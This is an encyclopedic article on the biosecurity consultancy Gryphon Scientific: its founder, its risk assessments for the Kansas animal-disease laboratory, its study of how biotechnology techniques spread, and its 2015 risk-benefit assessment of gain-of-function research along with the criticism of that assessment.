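# Gryphon Scientific's biodefense work and its 2023 testing of Anthropic's Claude

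## Gryphon Scientific and its government work before 2023

Gryphon Scientific was a small consulting company in Takoma Park, Maryland, that assessed biological risks, mainly for US government agencies. It opened in 2005, and the consultancy Deloitte bought substantially all its assets in April 2024. Its most prominent government project was the 2015 risk-benefit assessment of gain-of-function research, which here means experiments expected to make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In February 2023 the firm began working on large language models, the AI systems trained on text that underlie chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. It tested whether these models, including Claude's, could help someone misuse biology.

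That work called for biologists more than for programmers. A chatbot can answer a question about microbes fluently and still be wrong, and a correct answer may matter little if it is in any textbook. Telling these cases apart takes people who know the science and which steps most would-be attackers fail at. In his *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* to Senator Chuck Schumer's AI forum of December 6, 2023, the firm's founder wrote that Gryphon had used staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. They did red teaming, which means testing a system by playing the part of someone who wants to misuse it, and worked from a rubric, a fixed set of questions and marking standards. Red teaming is separate from measuring uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with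 other sources, such as the internet. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

The field in which Gryphon had worked until then distinguishes biosafety, the prevention of accidental infection or release, from biosecurity, the prevention of theft, sabotage or deliberate misuse of biological materials and knowledge. Biosecurity therefore includes information risk, the risk that published or supplied knowledge, rather than material, helps someone cause harm. Gryphon's staff used "biodefense" in a 2018 study of US policy, summarized in Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, to cover the capabilities needed to detect biological threats, respond to them and trace their source.

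### The founder and the firm

Casagrande has a bachelor's degree in chemistry and biology from Cornell University and a 2001 doctorate in experimental biology from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to a speaker's biography, *Rocco Casagrande*. From December 2002 to March 2003 he worked in Iraq for the United Nations commission looking for remnants of the country's weapons programs. He took part in more than 50 inspections and headed the commission's biological analysis laboratory.

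Casagrande described the job in a talk at MIT in March 2003, days before the US-led invasion. According to MIT News' *Proof of Iraqi weapons still elusive, U.N. inspector says*, an inspection usually took between one and six hours. The inspectors interviewed the site's supervisors and inventoried activities, equipment and reagents. They used sophisticated methods, such as analyzing microscopic traces, as well as plain police work, such as feeling whether a paper shredder was still warm. Casagrande reported the findings daily in writing to the Security Council.

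The central difficulty was that much biological equipment has both innocent and hostile uses, and he gave breweries as an example. The inspectors asked whether a brewery really made beer, whether its layout suited brewing, and whether the Iraqis had documented any equipment with a second use. He said the most significant question was whether the site could take part in a weapons program at all, whatever it was making. No inspection could settle the matter for the whole country, and he said that proving Iraq had no such weapons was "like disproving the existence of unicorns."

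Before Gryphon, Casagrande also led a team that built and tested real-time detectors for biological agents at the Boston biotechnology firm Surface Logix, and he ran the homeland security practice at Abt Associates, a large policy research company. He was Gryphon's managing director for years and had become its chair by 2023.

Margaret Rush, the chief scientific officer, still called Gryphon "a small consulting company" in her *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (2023), slides she prepared for a research agency of the US intelligence community. The firm assigned 14 of its own people to the 2015 assessment, its largest public undertaking of the period. In a recruitment notice, Gryphon told applicants that it relied mainly on literature research, interviews and the past experience of its staff in laboratories, policy offices and the field. It took what others had measured, filled the gaps with expert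 judgment and used the results to build a model or a set of ratings. The quality of this work depended heavily on the quality of the judgments, and one of the firm's first large projects ran into trouble over them.

### Accident risk at a Kansas laboratory

The Department of Homeland Security planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility for Manhattan, Kansas, to replace an aging animal-disease laboratory on Plum Island. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, questioned the department's analysis of how foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious livestock disease, might spread from the new building. In response, Congress ordered a site-specific risk assessment and a review of it by the National Research Council, which advises the government on behalf of the National Academies. Congress also barred the department from committing construction money until the review was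 complete.

Casagrande later told the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the federal board that the 2015 assessment was meant to inform, that Gryphon and a second contractor, Signature Science, had completed the site assessments together. His slide in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2015) does not show how they divided the work. The reviewers' criticisms therefore apply to a joint product, and nobody can attribute a particular error to Gryphon from the public record.

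The first assessment, finished in 2010, considered four ways virus could escape from the laboratory: through the air, on contaminated objects, in liquid waste and in solid waste. The assessors used a dispersion model to simulate the drift of airborne virus, an epidemic model to simulate the spread of infection between herds, and an economic model to estimate the cost of the outbreak to the national economy. They concluded that the laboratory posed "extremely low risk" compared with the chance of the disease arriving from elsewhere.

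The reviewers disagreed, using the assessors' own numbers. They explained in the National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* that the assessors had never added up the risk across all escape routes and the building's expected life of 50 years. When the committee did so, it found a nearly 70% chance of an escape that caused infection outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. If the risk p is the same and independent each year, that corresponds to a yearly risk of about 2.4% (from 1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.70), which is easy to call low.

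The committee thought that even this figure might be too small. The assessors had left out the daily washing of the animal pens, which throws large amounts of virus into the air, and the veterinary clinics next door, which were full of sick and susceptible animals. Their epidemic model covered only seven states and assumed, implausibly in the committee's view, that officials could find and cull between 120 and 720 herds a day.

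Congress ordered a revision, which was delivered in February 2012. The assessors now combined 142 separate events that could lead to a release and estimated a total probability of 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 per year, more than 600 times lower than the earlier figure. In 2010 they had named human error as the most likely cause of a release, but in 2012 they estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely than ordinary operations to cause one.

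The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) attributed some of the drop to more complete building plans. The committee called the revision a substantial improvement, clearer and more quantitative than the first attempt, but traced much of the remaining difference to optimistic inputs. The assessors had assumed, with little justification, that workers in Kansas would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled workers elsewhere. They had also treated some linked failures as independent, which makes a combination of failures look less likely than it is.

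Small errors like these grow when a model multiplies its inputs. If three factors are each ten times too low, the product is a thousand times too low, although no single factor looks outrageous. The committee also found that the assessors had exaggerated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes by ignoring how strong the building would be. It still judged the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects."

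Both versions covered only accidents, not terrorism or other malicious acts, so the project was biosafety work and gave Gryphon no practice in judging what an attacker could do. It did expose a shortage of evidence about human error in laboratories, which Casagrande continued to raise for years. In 2019 he published a paper with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, arguing that $10 million a year would pay for the seminal research on how laboratory accidents happen and what prevents them. In his April 2023 *Testimony Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, he said that the data were still missing and that laboratories had kept adding precautions without knowing which of them worked and which were "theater."

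### Gene synthesis, the national stockpile and nuclear triage

The slide on which Casagrande mentioned the Kansas assessments has three other entries. One is support for the federal guidance to companies that make custom synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). Biosecurity specialists are interested in these companies because customers can buy sequences they lack the skill to make. Casagrande's one-line entry names no client or method, so Gryphon's role in the guidance remains unclear. Another entry is a "systematic" risk-benefit analysis of the contents of the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines and medical supplies for emergencies. It also lacks details, though the task implies weighing different kinds of threats against each other, because money spent on a drug for one emergency can't be spent on another.

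The last entry, an analysis of whom to treat first after a nuclear attack, has a fuller public record. The Department of Health and Human Services sponsored the work, and *Using the Model of Resource and Time-Based Triage (MORTT)* (Casagrande, Wills and colleagues, 2011) presents the model. Triage means sorting casualties by priority. The usual systems treat the most urgent cases first because they assume there will be enough doctors for everyone who can be saved, but after a nuclear explosion there would not be enough. A surgical team that spends hours on one patient with a poor chance of survival may lose several others who needed less of its time.

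The model lets planners compare such choices in advance. The user enters the number of medical teams, the casualties and an order of priority. Each simulated team treats the next patient in that order for the average time the injury requires, then takes another. Waiting patients die at a rate that depends on their injury, and some patients die even after treatment. After 48 simulated hours, the model counts the survivors, and the user can run it again with a different order.

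Almost no civilian data exist on treatment in such circumstances, so Casagrande and colleagues used military planning files that list the tasks, staff and minutes needed to treat 435 conditions. They kept 177 of these and grouped them into 68 types of injury. They acknowledged that the model counted time in surgery but no time for surgeons to wash, eat or sleep, so its results would be too optimistic. They also said that only a real catastrophe with careful records could validate it. They intended the model for planning before a disaster, not for use at the bedside.

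### How fast techniques reach non-experts

None of these projects directly addressed how much expertise a person needs to do something dangerous, which is the question a chatbot raises. *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology*, a 2019 study in *Nature Biotechnology*, came closer. In it, Jackson, Sumner and six colleagues, including Casagrande, examined how long a new laboratory technique takes to spread from a few well-funded specialists to people with little training and little money. All eight worked at Gryphon, and the Department of Homeland Security funded the study through the research contractor Battelle.

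The team picked 22 techniques that had become widespread in molecular and cell biology, the oldest dating from 1937 and the newest from 2012. They reconstructed the history of each from papers, government reports, company records and course materials. Each history covered the first demonstration, the first repetition by another laboratory, the first use in a different biological system, the first commercial kits, the first companies to offer the technique as a paid service and the first university teaching. The team also used its own judgment to rate the skill and the money that each technique required at each stage as very high, high, medium or low. Low skill meant no training beyond secondary school biology, medium meant a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, high meant postgraduate or industrial experience, and very high meant that the technique needed several people with that level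 of experience.

Other laboratories repeated more than three-quarters of the new techniques within a year, and all of them within four years. The techniques took longer to spread beyond specialists. The median technique reached people with low skill and low resources after 12 to 13 years, and people with medium skill and resources in about half that time. Companies began offering the techniques as a service after a median of 16 years.

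Those medians combine old and new techniques, and the newer ones had shorter waits. To measure the change, Jackson and colleagues plotted each technique's waiting time against the year of its invention and fitted an exponential curve, T = A·e^(−kx), where T is the wait in years, x is the year of invention, and A and k are constants estimated from the data. Extended forward, the curve gives a wait of less than 4.5 years for a technique first published in 2020 and less than 3.5 years for one published in 2030. Treating these limits as exact puts k at about 0.025, so the wait shrinks by about 2.5% a year and halves in roughly 28 years. The curve for paid services falls more steeply and fits the data well, accounting for 81% of the variation. It puts the wait for a commercial provider at under 2.5 years, so a person who lacks the skill to carry out a technique may soon be able to hire someone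 who has it.

The evidence makes the forecast's general direction credible, but the exact figures of 4.5 and 3.5 years deserve less trust. Jackson and colleagues chose techniques that had succeeded, and among recent ones they could include only those that had spread quickly. A method invented in 2010 that will take 25 years to reach non-experts is left out of the calculation because it hasn't reached them yet, whereas a method from 1950 with the same wait is included. That alone would tilt the curve downward, most strongly at the recent end, where the forecast starts. They acknowledged the problem but thought it minor because the trend holds across the whole period. They also noted a bias in the other direction, since where evidence was hard to find, they would have dated a milestone too late and made the spread look slower than it was.

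Access to a technique also does not guarantee the ability to use it. *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability*, a 2021 reply in the same journal, makes this point in its title. The point matters for security as much as for science. A commercial kit or a university course shows that some people can use a technique with a teacher or a manual that covers the common mistakes, but not that a person working alone would succeed. Casagrande had recognized this in 2015, when he told the NSABB that Gryphon would ask whether tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and seldom write down, limits who can use published research.

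### Outbreak tools and a private client

The COVID-19 pandemic brought Gryphon a series of federal contracts, which Deloitte described after buying the firm. Gryphon built the Disease Outbreak Risk Assessment tool, or DORA, for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Defense Department that deals with weapons of mass destruction. DORA predicts how the COVID-19 virus will spread from one country to another. A second module estimates the risk that a previously unseen disease will spread, based on features the user enters. Casagrande had proposed a similar approach to the NSABB in 2015, which was to describe a pathogen by properties such as how easily it spreads and vary those properties to see which ones drive the risk.

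Gryphon's staff also screened nearly 200,000 publication titles for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health between June 2020 and October 2021 and wrote more than 2,600 summaries to guide workplace safety. A grant from the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences paid for training materials for first responders. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention commissioned a 2021 national survey of clinical laboratories to learn how much extra testing they could take on in an emergency. For the State Department, the firm developed a tool that high-containment laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia could use to check their defenses against cyberattack.

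Gryphon also had some experience building software on top of language models. Rush described a project for the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases in which staff collected Twitter posts, trained a classifier to identify vaccine misinformation, and converted about 3,500 publications into a searchable database. A language model then drafted explanations from the most relevant passages. Her slides date from October 2023 and do not show when the language-model work began, so it may have started before the tests of Claude or been developed alongside them.

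Open Philanthropy, a private grant-making organization, also paid Gryphon to find out how much research on human pathogens American companies and private nonprofits do, what kind of research it is, and how well they can oversee it. No register of such work existed, so Casagrande, Dan Greene and three colleagues combined data from multiple sources. They estimated that the private sector performs about a quarter of all human pathogen research in the United States.

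The figure matters because much federal oversight depends on who pays for the research or on whether the pathogen is on a list of controlled agents. In House testimony in April 2023, Casagrande said that a privately funded group could try to make an unlisted virus more deadly or more transmissible in a makeshift laboratory, and that no federal body could check its precautions or order it to stop as long as its purposes were peaceful. He asked Congress to put all research on dangerous pathogens under a single system of biosafety oversight, whoever funds it, and estimated that the research, standards and training to support it would cost about $60 million a year.

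## The 2015 risk-benefit assessment of gain-of-function research

The assessment grew out of a dispute over two experiments with bird flu. According to a working paper from the NSABB (2015), the federal biosecurity board, two research groups engineered bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals through the air. The plan to publish the results caused so much controversy that influenza researchers voluntarily suspended some of this work in 2012 while policymakers considered whether the federal government should fund it. Safety incidents at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 revived the dispute, although they did not involve gain-of-function work as such.

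On October 17, 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Researchers could still study the natural viruses, unless they expected their tests to have one of these effects. The government also asked scientists with other funding to pause such work voluntarily.

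Five days later the government asked the NSABB to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits of this research and to recommend how to evaluate proposals for it. The office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that administers the board commissioned two studies to help. Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, analyzed the ethics, and Gryphon assessed the risks and benefits.

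### The contract and its dates

NIH awarded Gryphon the $1.1 million contract in March 2015, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, a news story from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. Gryphon hired two subcontractors, Signature Science, its partner on the Kansas assessments, and Abt Associates, Casagrande's former employer. The subcontractors supplied eight people and Gryphon supplied 14. Casagrande told the board in May 2015 that each subcontractor had one discrete analytical task.

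That same month, the board approved its instructions for the study, set out in NSABB's *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). A timeline in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* shows that Gryphon presented its work plan in June and its results in November, eight months after the award. The draft final report, dated December 8, 2015, was 1,001 pages long. Casagrande presented it to the full board on January 7, 2016.

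Pandora Report, which hosts an archive of the firm's papers, dates the commission to 2016, a year too late, probably because the final version of the assessment is dated April 2016.

Gryphon did not do everything in the board's framework. Casagrande said in September 2015 that the team would assess only risks to human health, because too little was known to estimate a new strain's effects on poultry, pigs or the economy. The team also considered only research that laboratories might carry out within five years, though it counted benefits from that research even if they came later.

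### From a laboratory accident to an outbreak

A laboratory accident does not lead automatically to a pandemic. Most accidents infect nobody, and most infections die out before they spread far. Gryphon therefore divided the path into stages and modeled each one separately, then combined them in a single formula:

Risk = (probability of an infection outside containment) × (probability that the resulting outbreak escapes local control) × (consequences of a global outbreak)

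The consequences are the numbers of people who fall ill and die.

For the first term, the team read incident reports and earlier risk assessments and identified the most common or most dangerous kinds of accident. These included spills, needle injuries, animal bites, mishandled shipments and earthquakes. The team then drew a fault tree for each, a branching diagram showing what happens if each safeguard works or fails.

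Gryphon Scientific's *Supplemental Information* (2024), a technical annex to the assessment, explains how the trees are calculated. A tree starts with the amount of infectious material the worker is handling. Each branch then multiplies this amount by a reduction factor, which ranges from 0 if a safeguard stops everything to 1 if it has no effect. If two safeguards each let through one part in a hundred, one part in ten thousand escapes when both work, and one part in a hundred escapes when one fails. Some safeguards matter for only one route. A respirator, for example, reduces what a worker breathes in but does nothing about contaminated hands.

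Few of these quantities have a single known value, so Gryphon used Monte Carlo sampling. The computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity from its plausible range, runs through the tree, records the result, and repeats with new values. After many runs, the results form a distribution that shows the typical outcome and how much it may vary.

The ranges often came from interviews. Meyer and Casagrande (2016), in *Additional Interview Data*, report 86 interviewees for the whole assessment, from graduate students to heads of laboratories, along with government and industry representatives. Gryphon Scientific's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) has separate questions for laboratory safety officials, staff at local hospitals and public health officials. Much of the information needed for the model was too mundane for anyone to have published.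 Researchers said, for instance, that they ran a centrifuge from every other working day to five times a day, which the team converted into 125 to 1,250 runs a year.

When interviewees could give only a minimum and a maximum, the team treated every value in between as equally likely. When they could also give a typical value, the team used a triangular distribution that peaked there. For ranges that covered more than a factor of ten, Gryphon sampled the exponent uniformly instead of the value itself. If a quantity can lie anywhere between 100 and 100 million, ordinary uniform sampling puts half the draws above 50 million, so small values hardly ever appear. Sampling the exponent lowers that midpoint to 100,000. Gryphon argued that this was closer to laboratory practice, in which researchers dilute their samples many times over.

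The inputs varied widely in quality. For air filters, the team had thirteen years of maintenance records from an Australian animal-disease laboratory. For the fans that keep air flowing in the right direction, it had one source on nuclear power plants and another on fusion research. The annual failure rates in the two sources differed more than a thousandfold, and the team used the whole range.

The largest gap in the data was on human error. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), written by two members of the team, called human error the dominant part of the accident risk. Most accidents start with a person's mistake, and people fail more often than machines do. In one group of scenarios, the median chance that an exhaust fan would fail was about thirty times lower than the chance that someone would respond wrongly to the alarm. Yet the team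 found only one source that had measured errors in a biological laboratory setting, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. For everything else, it borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

The 2015 assessment still handled human error better than the 2012 Kansas assessment had. Ritterson and Casagrande complained that earlier assessments had either left out human error or applied one flat rate to every kind of mistake. Their example of the flat rate was the Kansas assessment, which their own firm had helped write. In 2015 the team gave different rates to different kinds of error, such as forgetting a rule and lacking the knowledge to notice a fault. But the borrowed rates could still be wrong for laboratories, and running the simulation more times could not correct them.

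### From an outbreak to a pandemic

Gryphon used a branching process for the second term, which it developed with James Lloyd-Smith, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. The model starts with one infected person and randomly draws how many others that person infects, then does the same for each of those people. The outbreak is over if every chain of infection ends.

The draws depend on R0, the average number of people each case infects, and k, which measures how evenly infections are distributed among cases. When k is low, as with SARS, most patients infect nobody and a few infect a great many, while influenza has a higher k and spreads more evenly. In the usual form of this model, the chance that a given case infects nobody is (1 + R0/k)^(−k). If R0 is 1.5, this chance is 40% when k is 1 and 76% when k is 0.1. Two diseases with the same R0 can therefore differ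 greatly in how often an outbreak gets started.

The team tracked laboratory workers separately from the rest of the community because the two groups are subject to different controls. A laboratory that knows about an accident can monitor the worker's health and isolate the worker early, but nobody does this for the rest of the community.

Gryphon simulated outbreaks that escaped local control with an influenza model that federal health agencies already used for planning. This compartment model divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and calculates how many move from one group to the next each day. It treats children and the elderly separately because they spread influenza differently and are affected by it differently. The agencies had built the model for the United States, so Gryphon ran it for several world regions with local figures for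 age, household size, classroom size and vaccination. When Gryphon checked the model on seasonal influenza, the best guess was 40,000 deaths, which Casagrande said the historical data supported.

The team had also planned to model how bird flu passes between wild birds, poultry and people, but gave up because too much was unknown. For viruses that spread only among birds, the team assumed that an outbreak would cause between zero and 1,000 human cases, the historical range, with every number equally likely. This assumption is largely a placeholder, and the detailed modeling elsewhere in the assessment does not apply to this pathway.

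Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reviewed Gryphon's estimates for seasonal influenza in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015). Gryphon estimated that about 2% of laboratory infections would start a local outbreak and that about 20% of those outbreaks would spread around the world. Together, these figures mean that about one laboratory infection in 250 would lead to a global outbreak.

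### Comparison with a baseline

NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. Gryphon could not estimate this confidently because nobody knew how often laboratory workers become infected. It instead calculated how much the risk would change if a laboratory worked with a modified virus rather than a natural one.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is easier. Suppose a laboratory working with a natural virus has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an infection outside containment. The resulting outbreak has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping local control, and a global outbreak kills a million people. The expected toll is 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10 deaths a year. Now suppose a modified virus is twice as likely to escape local control and would kill three times as many people. The expected toll rises sixfold, to 60 deaths a year.

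If the true accident rate is ten times lower, the tolls fall to 1 and 6 deaths, but the ratio is still 6, because the unknown rate cancels out as long as it is the same for both viruses. If the laboratory handled the modified virus under stricter conditions that made infections four times less likely, the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5.

The ratio doesn't show whether the initial risk was worth worrying about. A sixfold increase means five extra expected deaths a year in one version of the example and fifty in the other.

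Casagrande presented the first term of the formula in the same relative form. The figures below give the probability of a laboratory infection relative to that in seasonal influenza work, which is set at 1. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with higher levels requiring stricter precautions.

| Virus | Biosafety level | Relative probability of an infection | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | 2 | 1 | by definition |
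| Avian influenza | 3 | 0.43 | 0.21–0.90 |
| Pandemic influenza | 3 | 0.10 | 0.07–0.15 |
| SARS | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| MERS | 3 | 0.01 | 0.006–0.02 |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated results. The avian influenza figure is high because it includes infections of wild birds, which account for most of it.

These numbers compare the viruses together with the precautions that laboratories usually take when handling them. Seasonal influenza comes out worst partly because researchers handle it at level 2, without the respirators that they wear at level 3. The figures do not cover what happens after an infection, where the viruses differ most. The ranges also understate the uncertainty. If the borrowed rates of human error are too low by the same factor for every laboratory, the ratios stay the same and the ranges do not reflect the mistake.

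Gryphon did estimate the absolute risk, with heavy caveats. It knew of no laboratory-acquired infections in about 100 relevant laboratories over twenty years, but some might have gone unnoticed or unreported. If there had been three, it calculated, these laboratories could trigger a global pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Using the central figures of three infections in twenty years and one in 250 leading to a pandemic, the interval is about 1,700 years. The estimate depends on the guess of three infections, which Klotz thought too low.

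The total risk also depends on how many laboratories do the research, so the team examined how such work spreads. It estimated from publications that about 40 American groups had the ability and interest to do it. It also traced the spread of three earlier discoveries in virology. One had barely spread, while the most widely adopted had reached about 30 groups in the United States and 70 worldwide. The team found staff links between just under a third of the laboratories that took up such work and the laboratories that had done it in the first three years. Four years later, the firm studied the broader question of how laboratory techniques reach non-experts.

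### What the accident model found

Most modifications made little difference by this measure. The January 2016 version of the assessment concluded that an influenza virus would pose more pandemic risk than any known natural strain only if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Some of the changes that raised the calculated risk might be impossible to achieve or have no scientific use. For seasonal influenza, moving the work from biosafety level 2 to level 3 might offset the added danger of a modified strain.

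Findings like these depend on the natural strain chosen for comparison. For pandemic influenza, the summary used the 1918 virus, one of the deadliest on record, and almost any modified virus looks mild beside it. Casagrande later explained that when the team chose it, hardly anyone was proposing to stop research on the natural 1918 virus, so it seemed a reasonable marker for the most risk that society would accept.

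The team then had to revise the marker. People exposed to the 2009 pandemic strain had some protection against the 1918 virus, so it would spread much less well today. In the revised calculation, another natural strain from the twentieth century overtook it, with more than 100 times as many cases worldwide and a death rate about a tenth as high. If both figures are taken at face value, the number of deaths is roughly ten times as high. The revision changed the ranking of natural viruses, which in turn changed the list of modifications that seemed to matter, even though there was no new information about gain-of-function experiments.

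In slides for a National Academies symposium in March 2016, Casagrande showed how a reviewer could use the report to judge a single proposal. The reviewer would describe the original strain, consider how the experiment could change it, look up how that change would affect the probability of escape and the consequences, and multiply the two effects. In one example, a change to a recent seasonal influenza strain made escape two to three times as likely and increased deaths tenfold, so the risk rose by a factor of 20 to 30. It was still unclear whether the resulting illnesses would add to the normal influenza season or replace part of it.

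Casagrande acknowledged that such a figure could justify extra precautions for the modified virus but could not settle a funding decision. To judge whether a tenfold or hundredfold increase was too much, a reviewer would need an agreed limit on acceptable risk, and there was none. Casagrande thought much of the public disagreement was about where that limit should lie. Casagrande also asked whether it made sense to refuse money for work on a modified virus while paying for more dangerous work "down the hall" on a natural one.

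### Deliberate acts

The biosecurity part of the assessment started with hostile acts against a laboratory. The team collected past incidents, sorted them by who was responsible and what they had done, and compared them with the security measures that laboratories must have. Casagrande had told the board that this method typically relies on classified data, but the team used open sources and conversations with security, intelligence and law enforcement professionals. According to the NSABB, the assessment found that the most probable threats involved insiders, or outsiders working with them, and that outsiders acting alone had little chance of success if the required security worked.

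The causes of laboratory accidents can be counted, but the probability that someone will attack a laboratory depends on intentions, and the historical record is too sparse to estimate a rate. Gryphon instead calculated how often a hostile act would have to succeed for its risk to equal the risk from accidents, and left readers to judge whether that frequency was plausible.

The calculation could reuse the accident model. Once a local outbreak has begun, it makes little difference whether the first infection was accidental or deliberate, so the later terms of the formula are the same and cancel out. What remains is

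f = a × (p₁ / p₂)

where a is the yearly rate of accidental laboratory infections, p₁ is the chance that one of them starts a local outbreak, p₂ is the chance that a secret infection of a member of the public does so, and f is the frequency at which the two risks are equal. The second chance is much higher, because laboratory workers have health monitoring and isolation procedures. With invented values of one accidental infection every five years, a p₁ of 2% and a p₂ of 50%, f is 0.2 × 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.008 a year, or once in 125 years.

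Gryphon's own answer was once every 50 to 200 years. The team judged that thefts and similar security breaches had occurred often enough to make this frequency credible, and Casagrande told the board that biosecurity deserved as much consideration as biosafety. Tom Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security criticized other parts of the assessment but thought this conclusion was notable because safety had dominated the debate for the previous three years, according to minutes from the NSABB (2016).

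The method makes a vague fear specific enough to debate, but it is weaker as proof that the two risks are equal. The threshold refers to acts that infect someone, whereas the historical record consists largely of breaches, many of which may infect nobody. The threshold also depends on the rate of accidental infections, which Gryphon had been unable to establish. If accidents are rarer than Gryphon assumed, hostile acts could match their risk at an even lower frequency. This uncertainty weakens the figure of 50 to 200 years more than it weakens the case for taking biosecurity seriously.

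### What published knowledge adds

The second part of the biosecurity work examined information risk, the possibility that an attacker might use results published in a journal without needing to enter a laboratory. The team again made a comparison, asking what gain-of-function research would let someone do that they could not already do with natural pathogens and existing publications.

Gryphon's team first considered whether a given modification would be of any additional use to someone who wanted to cause harm. Some changes that made accidents more dangerous would give an attacker no real advantage. For the remaining modifications, the team searched the literature for published ways to achieve them. If it found one, it counted the information risk as already realized, and further research would add little to that risk.

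In the last step, the team looked at how simple each method was, what resources and skill it required, and which kinds of hostile groups had both the ability and the motive to use it. Casagrande's plan had also called for considering tacit knowledge here.

The team found minimal remaining information risk for one of the two virus families because the relevant methods were already published. It found significant remaining risk for the other, although a lack of suitable laboratory models was holding back the research that might create it. The board's working group summarized the findings more reassuringly, describing the information risk from future studies of all the viruses as small. Casagrande warned that research on other contagious pathogens, which the contract did not cover, could easily create new information risk.

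By searching for existing publications, Gryphon avoided attributing to new research the risk from information that was already available. The weakness of this approach is its assumption that information adds no further risk once it has been published. A published method may be scattered across several papers or written for specialists, and a clearer account could still help someone who had failed to follow the original. Gryphon knew of this problem, and its 2015 plan included the question of whether publishing more routes to the same result would increase the risk of misuse, even if none of them was uniquely dangerous. The problem became more pressing when the firm began to test chatbots, which can explain published material on request.

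### The benefits and the alternatives

The benefit assessment compared gain-of-function research with other ways of reaching the same scientific or medical goal. Gryphon's staff read the literature on the controversy, listed the arguments for and against the research, and contacted every author who had made one. They then tried to confirm or refute each argument, partly by interviewing researchers, vaccine developers and people who monitored influenza.

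Gryphon's team worked backward from public health needs. Vaccines, for example, reach the public only six months or more after a pandemic begins. Manufacturers could shorten the delay with faster-growing vaccine strains, which gain-of-function methods help to produce. They could also develop new types of vaccine, or add adjuvants, substances that allow the same supply of vaccine to protect more people. The team examined the obstacles to each option. Only one pandemic vaccine with an adjuvant was licensed at the time, so an alternative that was possible in principle was not necessarily ready to use.

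The assessment counted a benefit as unique if no other approach could provide it. The clearest case was the research on vaccine strains, which the team called the only way to improve vaccine production in the near term. The team also found that some work on coronaviruses was critical for developing animal models of the diseases they cause, which scientists need to test treatments. Gain-of-function results could also help officials decide which animal influenza viruses to prepare for, especially when a virus had just emerged, but other kinds of data contributed more.

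Many of the alternatives were also safer. Computer studies carried no risk of infection, and experiments with isolated parts of a virus carried almost none. Other alternatives used natural strains, which is partly why the team chose those strains as the baseline. With that baseline, readers could see how much risk a laboratory would avoid by switching methods.

The team described the benefits without quantifying them. It identified the scientific, technical and regulatory barriers that might prevent each benefit, as a rough guide to its likelihood, and considered whether the benefits would reach other countries, since a pandemic certainly would. It expressed the risks as multiples of a baseline, so they could not be subtracted from the benefits.

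The interviews also gave an uneven view of the alternatives to gain-of-function research. At the January 2016 meeting, the microbiologist David Relman asked whether Gryphon had spoken to scientists who avoided such research altogether. Corey Meyer, who worked on the assessment, replied that all the researchers interviewed used both gain-of-function and alternative approaches, and chose the safer one whenever they could. Gryphon had sought out scientists who used only alternatives, but few had responded.

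## Criticism of the assessment and what policymakers did with it

Outside readers had about a month to study the draft before the NSABB discussed it on January 7 and 8, 2016. Because the draft was long and he had so little time, Klotz, who wanted a ban on creating live bird flu viruses that spread through the air, read only the chapter on accidents. The board's working group was more favorable. Its co-chair, Joseph Kanabrocki, told the meeting that the group had found the assessment thorough and rigorous, and attributed its limitations mainly to missing data, according to the NSABB's minutes.

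The invited speakers criticized the assessment from opposing positions. Inglesby, Relman and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought Gryphon had made the research look too safe and too useful. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, who had led one of the two original bird flu experiments, thought Gryphon had overlooked the precautions that made such work safe. Kanta Subbarao of NIH and Dan Jernigan of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defended the value of the research and questioned how Gryphon had treated immunity in the population.

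### Relative and absolute risk

Both sides objected to the comparison of modified viruses with natural ones. Fouchier said that these natural viruses had caused no major outbreaks. If so, a modified virus could be much riskier than they are and still pose little risk. Klotz and Lipsitch wanted to know how many deaths to expect, and each calculated this from Gryphon's figures.

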